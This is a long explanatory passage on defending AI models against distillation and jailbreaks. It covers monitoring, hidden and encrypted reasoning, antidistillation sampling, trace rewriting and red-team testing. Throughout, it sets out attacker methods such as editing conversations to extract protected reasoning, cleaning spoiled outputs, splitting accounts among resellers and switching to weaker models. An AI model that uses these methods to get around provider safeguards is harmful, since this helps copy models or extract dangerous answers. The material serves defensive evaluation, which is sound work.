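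Anthropic calculated the 90 to 99% reduction from its own estimates of how much reasoning distillers extracted, so the figure may leave out anyone it failed to identify. The figure also combines the effect of the classifier with that of other measures, such as preserved thinking, which restricts changes to earlier parts of a conversation. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, and that Anthropic does not know how long the results will last.

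Detection also costs the provider revenue, because distillers pay for their queries. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic acknowledges giving up a meaningful amount of revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic. A company that needs the income has a reason not to investigate its largest customers too closely. An assessor should ask who decides whether to ban a large account, and whether that person also has a sales target.

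### Sharing evidence between companies

Attackers often use several companies' models, so each provider may see only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for its fake characters, another company's model to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third model to create pictures. The covert research platform used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

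Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Indicators are details, such as IP addresses and web domains, that help others recognise the same attacker. They are most useful while the attacker is still using the same equipment. If a company takes a month to share a list of IP addresses, most may already be out of use.

Sharing also makes it harder for an attacker to escape a ban by moving to another provider. Anthropic has urged other companies to build similar defences, because otherwise distillers can switch to a model with weaker protection. The argument is sound, though a distiller forced to copy a less capable model is still worse off.

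An honest customer could lose access to several services at once if one company wrongly links them to an attack and shares the details with others. The recipients should therefore treat a shared indicator as a reason to investigate, and customers need a way to appeal to each company.

### What monitoring misses

A cloud company that resells Claude may hold a customer's payment and identity details, while Anthropic has more experience recognizing distillation. If an attacker splits 100 accounts evenly among four sellers, each seller can compare only 25, which may not give any of them enough evidence to act. An assessor should ask which company monitors cloud customers, what it can see, and whether it can match those customers with accounts elsewhere.

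**Mixed traffic.** When a reseller combines an attacker's queries with those of ordinary customers, the attack pattern is diluted. Suppose a reseller's account sends 10,000 ordinary queries a day, which produce ten false flags on average. One customer then adds 50 attack queries a day, which produce ten more. The account now has 20 flags a day, a rate of about 0.2%. An account of that size with no attacker would have at least 20 flags on about one day in 290, so one such day is suspicious but not enough for a ban. After ten such days, the account would have 200 flags instead of the expected 100, which chance could hardly explain.

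But an attacker may not need ten days. Anthropic describes a reseller's account on which one customer produced a complete grant application in about an hour. Monitoring could show that the account belonged to a reseller, but by then the customer had the document. For short jobs like this, the provider has to rely on classifiers that act during the conversation, and in this case they didn't block the request.

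**Limits on data retention.** Some customers, such as law firms and hospitals, may have good reasons to want a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider can't compare the text with later queries. The covert research platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content. After Anthropic's bans, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

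According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, security professionals must give up this privacy and have data retention switched on to join the programme that reduces blocks on their work. A provider could also delete the text and keep only fingerprints of the kind Blacklight uses, or a count of flags, which would preserve some ability to spot patterns. However, a fingerprint can still reveal that two customers sent the same thing, and some agreements may not allow the provider to keep these records.

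**Finished attacks.** The provider can't observe a search run on a surrogate, but monitoring can help once other people start using the jailbreak it produced. If hundreds of accounts send nearly the same text, the provider can use one known example to search its stored traffic for the rest. The first users will probably have their answers by then. Fernhill's attacker needs only 50 successful queries and could send them all before anyone else has used the same jailbreak.

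## Limiting what each answer reveals

By the time a provider links a group of accounts to a distillation campaign, the people behind it have already collected some of the model's answers, so providers also try to make each answer less useful as training data. *DistillGuard* distinguishes defences that give the attacker less information from those that alter the text to make it harder to learn from.

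If a student model learns half as much from each answer, the attacker needs about twice as many queries for the same result. The 600,000 answers that someone with 20 Fernhill accounts could collect in 60 days would then train a student about as well as 300,000 full ones. Sending more queries may not make up the difference, because a student's gains level off as its training set grows. But honest customers usually get the same text as distillers, so they lose whatever the provider removes.

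These defences do little against jailbreaks, since someone who wants harmful instructions rarely needs the reasoning behind them. Providers had already taken the main step against parameter extraction when they withdrew log-probabilities. The defences therefore mainly target distillation.

### Hidden and summarised reasoning

The Frontier Model Forum counts attacks on reasoning traces among the most urgent forms of distillation. Google's Gemini models at first showed users their traces, but Google soon hid them, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. Like OpenAI, Anthropic returned summaries of the traces for Claude 4. A summary shows roughly how the model reached its answer but leaves out many of the small steps a student model would learn to imitate.

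Anthropic found that student models trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, while those trained on summaries solved 71.8%. This gap of 8.6 percentage points, or about 43 problems, is a little wider than the three to seven points that *Compress-Distill* found with shortened traces.

Students trained on summaries of Claude's reasoning solved 89% as many problems as students trained on its full reasoning, but that figure overstates how much of the benefit summaries preserve because it includes problems the students could already solve before training. If they started at 60%, full reasoning added 20.4 percentage points and summaries added 11.8, so summaries preserved 58% of the improvement. If they started at 70%, summaries preserved only 17%. An assessor therefore needs the starting score to judge how well summaries protect a model.

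*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI also found exact traces more useful than summaries for training student models. The students learned coding and defensive security work, and those trained on exact traces still did better than those trained on summaries after a small amount of reinforcement learning.

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that simple attacks using data that current APIs readily provide improved a student model's reasoning as much as more sophisticated attacks that extract the full hidden reasoning traces. They argue that a defence probably won't work if it reveals enough for an attacker to roughly reconstruct the reasoning.

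The amount of reinforcement learning may explain why the two results differ. A student model that gets a lot of it depends less on the quality of the examples it started with. Summaries should therefore hinder a small team that can afford only basic training more than they hinder a large AI company, which would do the reinforcement learning anyway. Most of the companies that Anthropic accuses are large AI companies.

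### Encrypted reasoning and preserved thinking

Even when a provider hides the reasoning, the model may need it again later in the conversation. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks". The customer's software can't read them, but it sends them back with each new message so that Claude can continue where it left off.

Encryption hides the blocks from the customer, but Claude has to read them and might repeat what they contain. According to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*, distillers exploited this by editing earlier parts of a conversation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar problem beginning in July 2026, when a group manipulated OpenAI's models into reproducing protected reasoning without breaking the encryption.

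Preserved thinking is Anthropic's response. When a developer sends a thinking block back, the API checks that the system prompt, available tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced it. If they aren't, the API returns an error. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead. Claude then answers without them, and the API reports which ones it removed.

The rule depends on the model and the age of the account:

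| Model | Accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Older accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | Covered | Not covered |

Anthropic started with new accounts because it sees the most distillation-related abuse there. The rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which matters because distillers have spread their traffic across cloud companies. But on four of the six models, an older account that an attacker obtains is still exempt. An assessor should check which models a provider's claim covers, because protection on the newest one may not extend to the rest.

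A separate rule ties reasoning to the account that produced it. On Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the API drops any thinking block that comes from an unlinked account, then continues with the request. This protects private information if someone shares or leaks a transcript. It also makes bans more effective, because a distiller can't easily move half-finished work to a new account. Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts soon after a ban. Under this rule, the second pool would have had much less use for the reasoning the first had collected.

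Many programs edit a conversation as it goes along, most often to replace old messages with a short summary when the text gets too long. Others insert reminders or change which tools Claude can use. Any of these edits can now cause an error, so honest developers may have to rewrite software that worked before. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarise old messages and change tools, both still in beta.

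Dropping the blocks is quicker, but Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap because it can greatly increase the number of output tokens. If an agent writes an extra 1,000 tokens on each of 10,000 requests a day, the daily bill rises by $500 at $50 per million tokens. Leaving conversations unchanged also lets the API reuse earlier processing more often, which reduces costs and waiting times. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to do anything.

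OpenAI has adopted similar rules. O'Shei reports that OpenAI's API automatically drops the reasoning that follows an edited message, and that classifiers scan what a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. In OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra.

If those rates apply to each attempt, an attacker who wants 1,000 traces, as many as the s1 project used, would need about 1,850 attempts on the older model and 500,000 on the newer one. At ten cents per attempt, the cost rises from $185 to $50,000. The attacker would also have to make those attempts without losing too many accounts. This is a large improvement, but the rates cover only the attacks that OpenAI tested, and a new attack may work much better.

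A simpler measure is to remove prefill, which lets a user write the first words of an answer and so gives them more control over the rest. Anthropic no longer allows prefill on its newer models, which Libon and colleagues take as a sign that providers regard such features as a security matter. Their test of altered answers, described below, shows how much difference prefill can make.

### What customers lose when reasoning is hidden

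O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. When a company lets an AI agent work on its own, mistakes often show up first in the agent's reasoning. If staff can't see that reasoning, the agent may delete files or send a wrong order before anyone notices.

O'Shei admits that a model's written reasoning isn't always reliable, and a summary can still show that an agent has misunderstood its task. But a summary may leave out a sentence that would have alarmed a careful reader. While the provider can still inspect the full trace, a customer who sees only the summary must trust the provider to look for problems that matter mainly to the customer.

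As a compromise, a provider could give full traces only to customers it has reviewed, just as OpenAI restricts access to its strongest cybersecurity abilities. This would help companies that run agents where a mistake could be expensive. A reviewed customer could still leak or sell the traces, so the provider would have to limit how many traces it gives out.

### Antidistillation sampling

Some researchers want to leave the reasoning visible but make it bad training material. The best-studied method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. It changes the probabilities from which the software picks each token. In a simplified form based on the work of Allouah and colleagues, the rule is

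new probability ∝ original probability × e^(−λv)

where *v* estimates how much a token would help a student that trained on it, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0, nothing changes. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, with *v* = 2 for the first and *v* = 0 for the second. If λ is 0.5, the first token's probability falls from 50% to about 27%.

The provider doesn't know which student an attacker will train, so it estimates *v* with a small model of its own, called a proxy student. It compares the proxy with a very slightly altered copy to estimate which tokens would make a student worse at the task. The method relies on other students reacting in roughly the same way as the proxy.

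Changing the teacher's tokens also makes the teacher less accurate. Libon and colleagues found that in settings where the teacher still solved at least 70% of GSM8K problems, a 20% drop in the teacher's accuracy went with a drop of about 40% in the student's. A teacher that started at 90% would fall to 72%, and few paying customers would accept 28 wrong answers per 100 questions instead of 10.

### Testing the defence against a more determined attacker

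Libon and colleagues repeated the original experiment with the same models. The teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student had 3 billion. The data budget was 5,231 maths problems, or 70% of GSM8K. They tried five strengths of the defence and gradually gave the attacker more to work with.

| What the attacker could do | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the answers as they arrived | 5,231 | At the stronger settings, the student did worse than with no distillation at all |
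| Clean the collected text first | 5,231 | The student recovered much of the lost accuracy and beat the undistilled model at every setting |
| Clean the text and ask again after wrong answers | 10,462 or more | The student recovered nearly all of the loss at the three weakest settings |
| Do the same with as many queries as an honest customer would need | Depends on the setting | The student also recovered nearly all of the loss at the stronger settings |
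| Do the same with prefill | 5,231 to 20,924 | Accuracy rose by about five more points at every budget, and the loss almost disappeared at every setting with the larger budgets |

Cleaning the text takes no queries, so the original test had overestimated the protection even against the weakest attacker. Repeating questions within the same 5,231 queries added little, because the attacker then had to skip other problems. Doubling the budget to 10,462 queries made a real difference, and at Fernhill's price of three cents per query it costs only another $157.

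The same defence could therefore reduce the student's accuracy by about 40% or by only a few percent, depending on how many queries the tester allowed.

The test used small models and school-level maths, where answers are easy to check. An attacker collecting legal advice or long reports can't so easily tell which answers the defence has spoiled, so asking again may help less. But customers would have the same trouble, which makes the defence harder to justify for that kind of work.

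Allouah and colleagues found that an attacker can recover some of the loss without sending more queries. They describe distillation as a game in which the provider may change its answers only within a limit that keeps them useful, and the attacker then decides how to use them. A passive student gives every answer the same weight, while an adaptive one concentrates on those that seem most useful.

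On GSM8K and a harder set of maths problems, adaptive students scored roughly 50% higher than passive ones against the leading defences. For example, if a passive student scored 30%, an adaptive one would score about 45%. Allouah and colleagues treat this gain as a minimum because an attacker could combine the adaptive approach with other methods.

They also propose a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts, that blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a proxy student. If the proxy has a weight of 30%, the rule is

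new probability ∝ (teacher's probability)^0.7 × (proxy's probability)^0.3

Suppose the teacher gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, while the proxy gives them 10% and 90%. Blending the two lowers the teacher's preferred token to about 58%. The defence weakens the choices that a student wouldn't have made on its own, which are the ones it would learn most from, but these may also be the choices that make the teacher's answer correct.

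On GSM8K, this method took about 1.6 times the teacher's normal running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. An automated judge also rated its reasoning more highly. The slower defence protected better against passive students but lost much of that advantage against adaptive ones. The extra computation therefore makes little sense unless the provider expects unsophisticated attackers.

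Researchers usually test a student immediately after distillation, but Javaheri and colleagues found that some defences that looked effective in such tests failed after the student was trained further with reinforcement learning. A provider should repeat the test after reinforcement learning before relying on altered answers. Javaheri and colleagues suggest that defences working across batches of queries could do better.

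### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also let the model answer normally and then have a second model rewrite the reasoning. The second model has to make the steps less useful for training while keeping the final answer and the overall meaning. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*.

The researchers searched for good instructions for the second model in repeated rounds. In each round, one language model proposed new instructions, the second model used them to rewrite a set of traces, and the researchers trained small proxy students on the rewritten traces. They scored each set of instructions by how much accuracy the students lost, and the next proposals built on the earlier scores.

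The best version cut students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. This tradeoff looks much better than antidistillation sampling's. Stronger students lost more accuracy than weaker ones, perhaps because they learned the flawed reasoning more thoroughly. This pattern would be useful against companies whose own models are already good.

However, the 61.3% is the largest reduction, and it comes from a test with one query per prompt and no further effort by the attacker. The same weak assumption made antidistillation sampling look better than it was. Allouah and colleagues also found that trace rewriting can seriously reduce the quality of the reasoning. A customer who only wants the final number may not mind, but someone using the model to learn maths needs a clear explanation. Rewriting also adds a delay and the cost of running a second model.

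Ma and colleagues used the same technique to plant a watermark, a hidden association that a student learns during training. The provider can later check a suspected copy for this association with a few queries. In the researchers' tests, this check almost never produced a false alarm.

A watermark could help settle disputes like the one between Anthropic and the Chinese laboratories, where outsiders have seen little of the evidence, though it doesn't prevent copying. It would also do less harm to ordinary customers, since the method is meant to leave the teacher's and student's accuracy almost unchanged. Finding the watermark in a company's model would not prove that the company had queried the API itself, because it might have bought transcripts from someone else.

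### Changing the style for flagged users

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, propose altering answers only for users that a detector has flagged. Their method builds on earlier evidence that small models gain a lot from copying the style of a teacher's reasoning, even when they don't learn to reason much better. Spoiling that style might therefore remove much of the benefit.

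They use four styles:

- a loose stream of thoughts
- a digression into an unrelated problem
- a wrong approach that the model later abandons
- dense technical jargon.

The software produces a style by shifting the model's internal activity as it writes. First, the researchers collect pairs of answers to the same questions, one in the normal style and one in the new style. The average difference in internal activity between them gives a direction *v*, scaled to a length of one. While the model writes, the software replaces each activity pattern *x* with

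x + α × |x| × v

where |x| is the length of *x* and α sets the strength. If α is 0.1, the shift is a tenth as long as the original pattern. Scaling the shift in this way keeps the effect steady over a long answer. The service changes styles from one request to the next, so the attacker can't simply learn to recognise one of them.

Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested the method on Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google. They report that it made student models from several families learn less, while mostly preserving correct answers and adding little computation. It doesn't need a proxy student or a second model to rewrite the text, so a provider could run it more cheaply than the other methods.

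But the method assumes that the detector is right. Ngo and Chattopadhyay don't study the detector's design or accuracy, although any honest customers it wrongly flagged would get the altered answers. And if students gain mainly by copying style, an attacker who continues with reinforcement learning may be able to repair some of the damage, as happened with other defences.

### Secretly altering answers

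The US security agencies' September advisory proposes that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The argument for secrecy is fairly strong, because banned attackers know they have been caught and can move to new accounts. If they receive poor answers without knowing it, they may keep paying for data they can't use. At ten cents per query, they would waste $30,000 on 300,000 such answers, and they might discover the problem only after training a student model on them.

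Providers already use some deception. Libon and colleagues recount that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, revealed in March 2026 that the API could silently add descriptions of tools that didn't exist. A student model trained on the recorded sessions would presumably learn to look for those tools. The fake descriptions are relatively harmless to customers because they aren't meant to change the answers customers receive.

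Altering the answers sent to suspected distillers is more dangerous because some of them will be innocent. If 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are distillers, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 distillers and about 100 honest customers.

The harm to those customers depends on the method. If an honest company sends 10,000 requests a day and the share of correct answers falls from 90% to 72%, as in the earlier example, it would get 1,800 more wrong answers a day. It would see no error message, so it wouldn't know to appeal. A wrongly banned company at least knows it has a problem and can switch to a competitor.

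Methods that keep the final answer correct are less harmful, though a flagged customer may still pay for pages of useless digressions. They also suit maths better than programming, because a provider can spoil the reasoning in a maths answer and leave the result alone. In programming, the code is both the answer and the best training material, so a change large enough to hurt a student model is likely to make the code worse too. If that code runs a payment system or a medical device, the provider's deliberate mistake could harm other people.

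Spoiled answers could also reach people who may never have dealt with the provider, such as customers whose questions another AI company had secretly forwarded, or people who share a reseller's account with a distiller. Independent researchers are also likely to receive them, since they often send thousands of test questions from a single account, which can look a lot like distillation. The altered answers would then distort published results about how capable or safe the model is.

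A provider that has strong evidence against an account can usually suspend it, withhold its reasoning traces or give it shorter summaries. A distiller can notice these measures more easily than secretly altered answers, but so can an honest customer, who can then ask for a review. If a provider still wants to alter answers in secret, it should change only the reasoning, never the final answer or code, and only after a person has checked the evidence. It should also record every altered answer so it can warn and compensate anyone it wrongly suspected.

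## Testing the protection and reading providers' claims

Fernhill expects a jailbreak attacker with 20 accounts to lose them all after about 1,000 queries. This estimate depends on a flag rate from earlier trials and the assumption that accounts are suspended promptly. To test it, Fernhill has to let skilled people attack the complete service, including its account rules, and count what they get.

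### Attackers who adapt

Testers should know how the defences work and change their methods when an attack fails. Nasr and colleagues showed in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) that adaptive attacks could break most of the published defences they examined, though many had looked very strong in their original tests.

Real attackers also adapt when techniques fail. Anthropic describes an AI company that sent Claude over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. Suppose one technique in 1,000 works. A provider that tests 50 techniques would have about a 5% chance of finding one that works, while an attacker who tries 12,000 would find about 12.

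Testers also need to use the whole budget, which at Fernhill is 3,000 queries including the safety margin. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about

3 / n

If 300 attack queries all fail, the true success rate could still be 1%. If 3,000 all fail, it could still be 0.1%, and at that rate another attacker making 3,000 queries would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

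Attempts by the same team aren't fully independent, because people tend to stick to the approaches they know. Counting teams rather than attempts gives a more cautious estimate. If five equally skilled teams all fail, the chance that a sixth would succeed could still be as high as 45%. A provider that reports "no successful attacks" should also report how many teams tried, how skilled they were and how long they had.

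### Ordinary accounts and exempt ones

Some testers should have accounts that the provider has exempted from suspension, so that their results show how well the model and classifiers resist an uninterrupted search. Other testers should have ordinary accounts, to show how much protection the account rules add. Published tests tend to use only exempt accounts, as the AI Security Institute's automated search did.

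The ordinary accounts should go through the usual identity and payment checks, and the staff who review flags shouldn't know which accounts belong to testers. Otherwise, a quick suspension may only show that the staff were expecting an attack. For each account, the testers should record the number of queries and flags, the times of the first flag and the suspension, and how many harmful answers they got between those two times. They should also note whether the provider found their other accounts when it suspended one.

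A two-day test could make monitoring look worse than it is. Anthropic tries to trace suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation so that it can act against the whole operation instead of banning accounts one by one, and this investigation may take longer than the test. A short test can also make monitoring look better than it is, because a patient attacker could wait for old flags to expire. Fernhill assumes a 60-day campaign, so at least one trial should last 60 days.

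### A trial without access to the target

A separate team should develop its attack using the strongest available open-weight models, without querying Fernhill or seeing the other testers' results. It should then get ordinary accounts and send the finished prompts to Fernhill. Someone should also send the same 50 requests without the attack, since the model may answer a few of them anyway.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

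| Trial | Queries | Flags | Accounts lost | Harmful answers, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests, exempt account | 50 | 30 | Not applicable | 2 |
| Direct search, exempt accounts | 3,000 | 600 | Not applicable | 34 |
| Direct search, 20 ordinary accounts | 1,200 | 240 | 20 | 15 |
| Attack prepared elsewhere, 20 ordinary accounts | 200 | 20 | 1 | 24 |

Suspensions more than halved the success of the direct search, so Fernhill's account rules are worth having. But the prepared attack got 24 answers and lost only one account. If Fernhill published only the results of the two direct searches, readers would think the service was much safer than it is.

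The third trial also ended well short of the 3,000-query budget. Each account lasted for 60 queries, so reaching the full budget would take 50 accounts, 30 more than the trial used. At $20 each, those 30 would cost $600, which Fernhill's novice could easily afford. The provider should report this cost along with the number of accounts it suspended.

To test protection against distillation, the testers collect training data instead of harmful answers and measure the student model's score after further reinforcement learning. Using ordinary accounts is just as important here, because a distillation campaign may run for weeks without triggering a jailbreak classifier.

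### The effect on honest customers

Any provider can get a good result by refusing or suspending almost everyone. The testers should therefore apply the same rules and thresholds to at least a month of ordinary traffic and report how many legitimate requests the classifiers blocked and how many honest accounts the rules would have suspended.

An overall rate of wrongful suspensions can hide a much higher rate among some customers. If a provider wrongly suspends 20 of its 10,000 customers, the overall rate is only 0.2%. But if all 20 are among its 200 security firms, it has wrongly suspended 10% of those firms. Busy accounts and customers in sensitive fields therefore need separate figures.

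Successful appeals are a poor substitute for this count, because some customers will move to a competitor rather than appeal. Staff can instead review a random sample of suspended accounts, including those whose owners never complained.

### How to read Anthropic's 90 to 99% estimate

Providers also publish results from their real traffic, which outsiders can't reproduce. One example is Anthropic's October 2026 estimate, which relied on "early evidence" and concerned the amount of data that distillers harvested. The web page's short description refers to the "rate of distillation" instead. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes a narrower version, in which distillers extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

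The narrower claim is the safest one to use, because cutting the reasoning tokens by 99% doesn't cut the copied ability by the same amount. Distillers who lose the full reasoning can still collect final answers, code and summaries, and student models trained on summaries did only somewhat worse in Anthropic's own experiment.

The range is also wide, since a 90% cut lets out ten times as much reasoning as a 99% cut. If each of the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had yielded one reasoning trace, a 90% cut would have left about 15 million traces and a 99% cut about 1.5 million. Even the smaller number is nearly twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for R1's smaller models. The real number of traces was probably lower, because Alibaba also used Claude for other work.

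**Undetected extraction.** Anthropic can count only the reasoning tokens taken by distillers it has recognised. Suppose distillers were taking 120 million tokens a day, 20 million of them through accounts that Anthropic missed. If the recognised part falls by 95% and the missed part stays the same, the total falls to 25 million, a cut of 79%. If distillers also start taking another 20 million a day through missed accounts, the total cut is only 62.5%, but Anthropic would still report 95%.

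**Timing.** Anthropic published the estimate on 12 October, only six weeks after it began restricting new accounts and 18 days after it began charging for some blocked requests. Distillation campaigns can be short or irregular, so a few quiet weeks might look like a success. Outsiders could judge this better if Anthropic published the parts of the calculation separately:

tokens extracted = attempts × share that succeed × tokens per success

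If the number of attempts stayed the same but fewer succeeded, the defences probably caused the drop in successes. If attempts fell too, some distillers may have given up or gone elsewhere.

According to 许, the extraction classifier protects several newer models, among them Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5. The campaigns that Anthropic described in September mostly targeted older versions, such as Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8. It would help to know whether the estimate covers these older models and how much reasoning distillers can still get from them.

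Anthropic said it had not yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around all the new protections together, so the estimate mainly describes attackers who had had little time to adapt. The company that tried 12,000 techniques shows how much effort some attackers are willing to make.

O'Shei reports that OpenAI measured its fall from 54.0% to 0.2% on an internal red-teaming benchmark, so OpenAI knows how many attempts it made and how many succeeded. The precision of the result depends on the number of attempts. With 1,000 attempts, 0.2% would mean two successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.7%. Anthropic's estimate, by contrast, comes from real attackers but misses those the company failed to detect. A provider that published both kinds of result would make a stronger case than either company has made so far.

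Anthropic's estimate is still fairly good evidence that known distillers now get much less of Claude's reasoning. A tenfold fall is hard to explain as a small counting error, and the company gave up revenue to achieve it. But the estimate covers only Anthropic's platform, and distillers can get training data from other companies' models.

### Attackers who move to another model

Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills shows how this can happen. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity training data from Fable before releasing its GLM 5.3 model. Fable's cyber safeguards made the answers less useful, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged their safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu used the other company's model as the main teacher and Opus 4.6 mostly to grade that model's answers.

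Criminologists call this displacement, meaning that a crime prevented in one place happens in another. Fable's safeguards worked, but Zhipu still found another model to use as a teacher. We have only Anthropic's account of the motive, and Anthropic benefits from describing its newest safeguards as stronger than a competitor's. Still, a company that wants training data and doesn't much care where it comes from would likely move to an easier target.

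When one provider blocks distillers, they can switch to another, which can greatly reduce the overall benefit. Suppose distillers collect 100 million traces from provider A and 20 million from provider B. A then cuts the number taken from it by 95%, to 5 million. If distillers replace half of the missing 95 million with traces from B, the total falls from 120 million to 72.5 million, or by about 40%. If they replace all of them, the total stays at 120 million.

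Switching to another model can take very little effort. The covert research platform did it automatically for requests that Claude would refuse, so the researchers using it didn't have to choose another model themselves. Its developers also wrote a test that failed if one of those requests reached Claude.

A move to a weaker model can still reduce the harm. Anthropic found a biology researcher who worked only with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because of the classifiers on its stronger models. Anthropic estimates that over thousands of messages, the two models provided mostly clerical help and much less assistance than a stronger model would have. This is less reassuring for distillation, because a somewhat weaker model can be an equally good teacher.

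Anthropic's estimate also leaves out the July campaign that targeted the reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's restriction on new accounts can't have caused that campaign, which began earlier. Still, any estimate of total distillation would have to count both companies' traffic.

When one provider improves its defences, distillers may move to a competitor with weaker ones, and that competitor could gain revenue because distillers pay for their queries. To find out whether distillation is falling overall, several providers would need to count attempts and losses in the same way over the same period and let an outsider combine the results.

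### Who can check from outside

Government institutes can test safeguards with much better access than ordinary customers. But a test on exempt accounts, like the UK AI Security Institute's, doesn't measure how quickly a provider would stop a real attacker. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, bring in more people and ideas, but they don't measure this either if the provider gives participants special access and doesn't ban them for trying.

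Evaluators inside the company could examine enforcement directly. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them.

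However, Anthropic can remove information in certain categories, including legally privileged material, details of how its models work, and customer data, which makes up much of the evidence about account enforcement. METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to rely on METR's judgment.

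METR's work at Anthropic may not cover account enforcement or customer monitoring. The word "practices" is broad enough to include both, but the October assessment was about how much AI speeds up AI research, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Neither subject requires an evaluator to watch the provider detect and ban a dishonest customer.

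Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's work will include attacking models and testing their safeguards. That work could cover classifiers but leave out account bans. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see. Readers of an Accenture report should therefore ask who paid for it and what other business the two companies do together.

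In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. As with Anthropic, having an outside assessor doesn't mean that anyone has checked the account rules.

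An outside evaluator could check providers' claims without publishing any customer's name or messages. The most useful figures would be the typical delay between first flagging an attacker and suspending them, the number of queries answered during that delay, the share of linked accounts closed together, and the share of suspensions that were mistaken. To check the 90 to 99% estimate, the evaluator could run a small distillation project on ordinary accounts without warning the monitoring team, then compare the amount of reasoning collected with the amount Anthropic detected.
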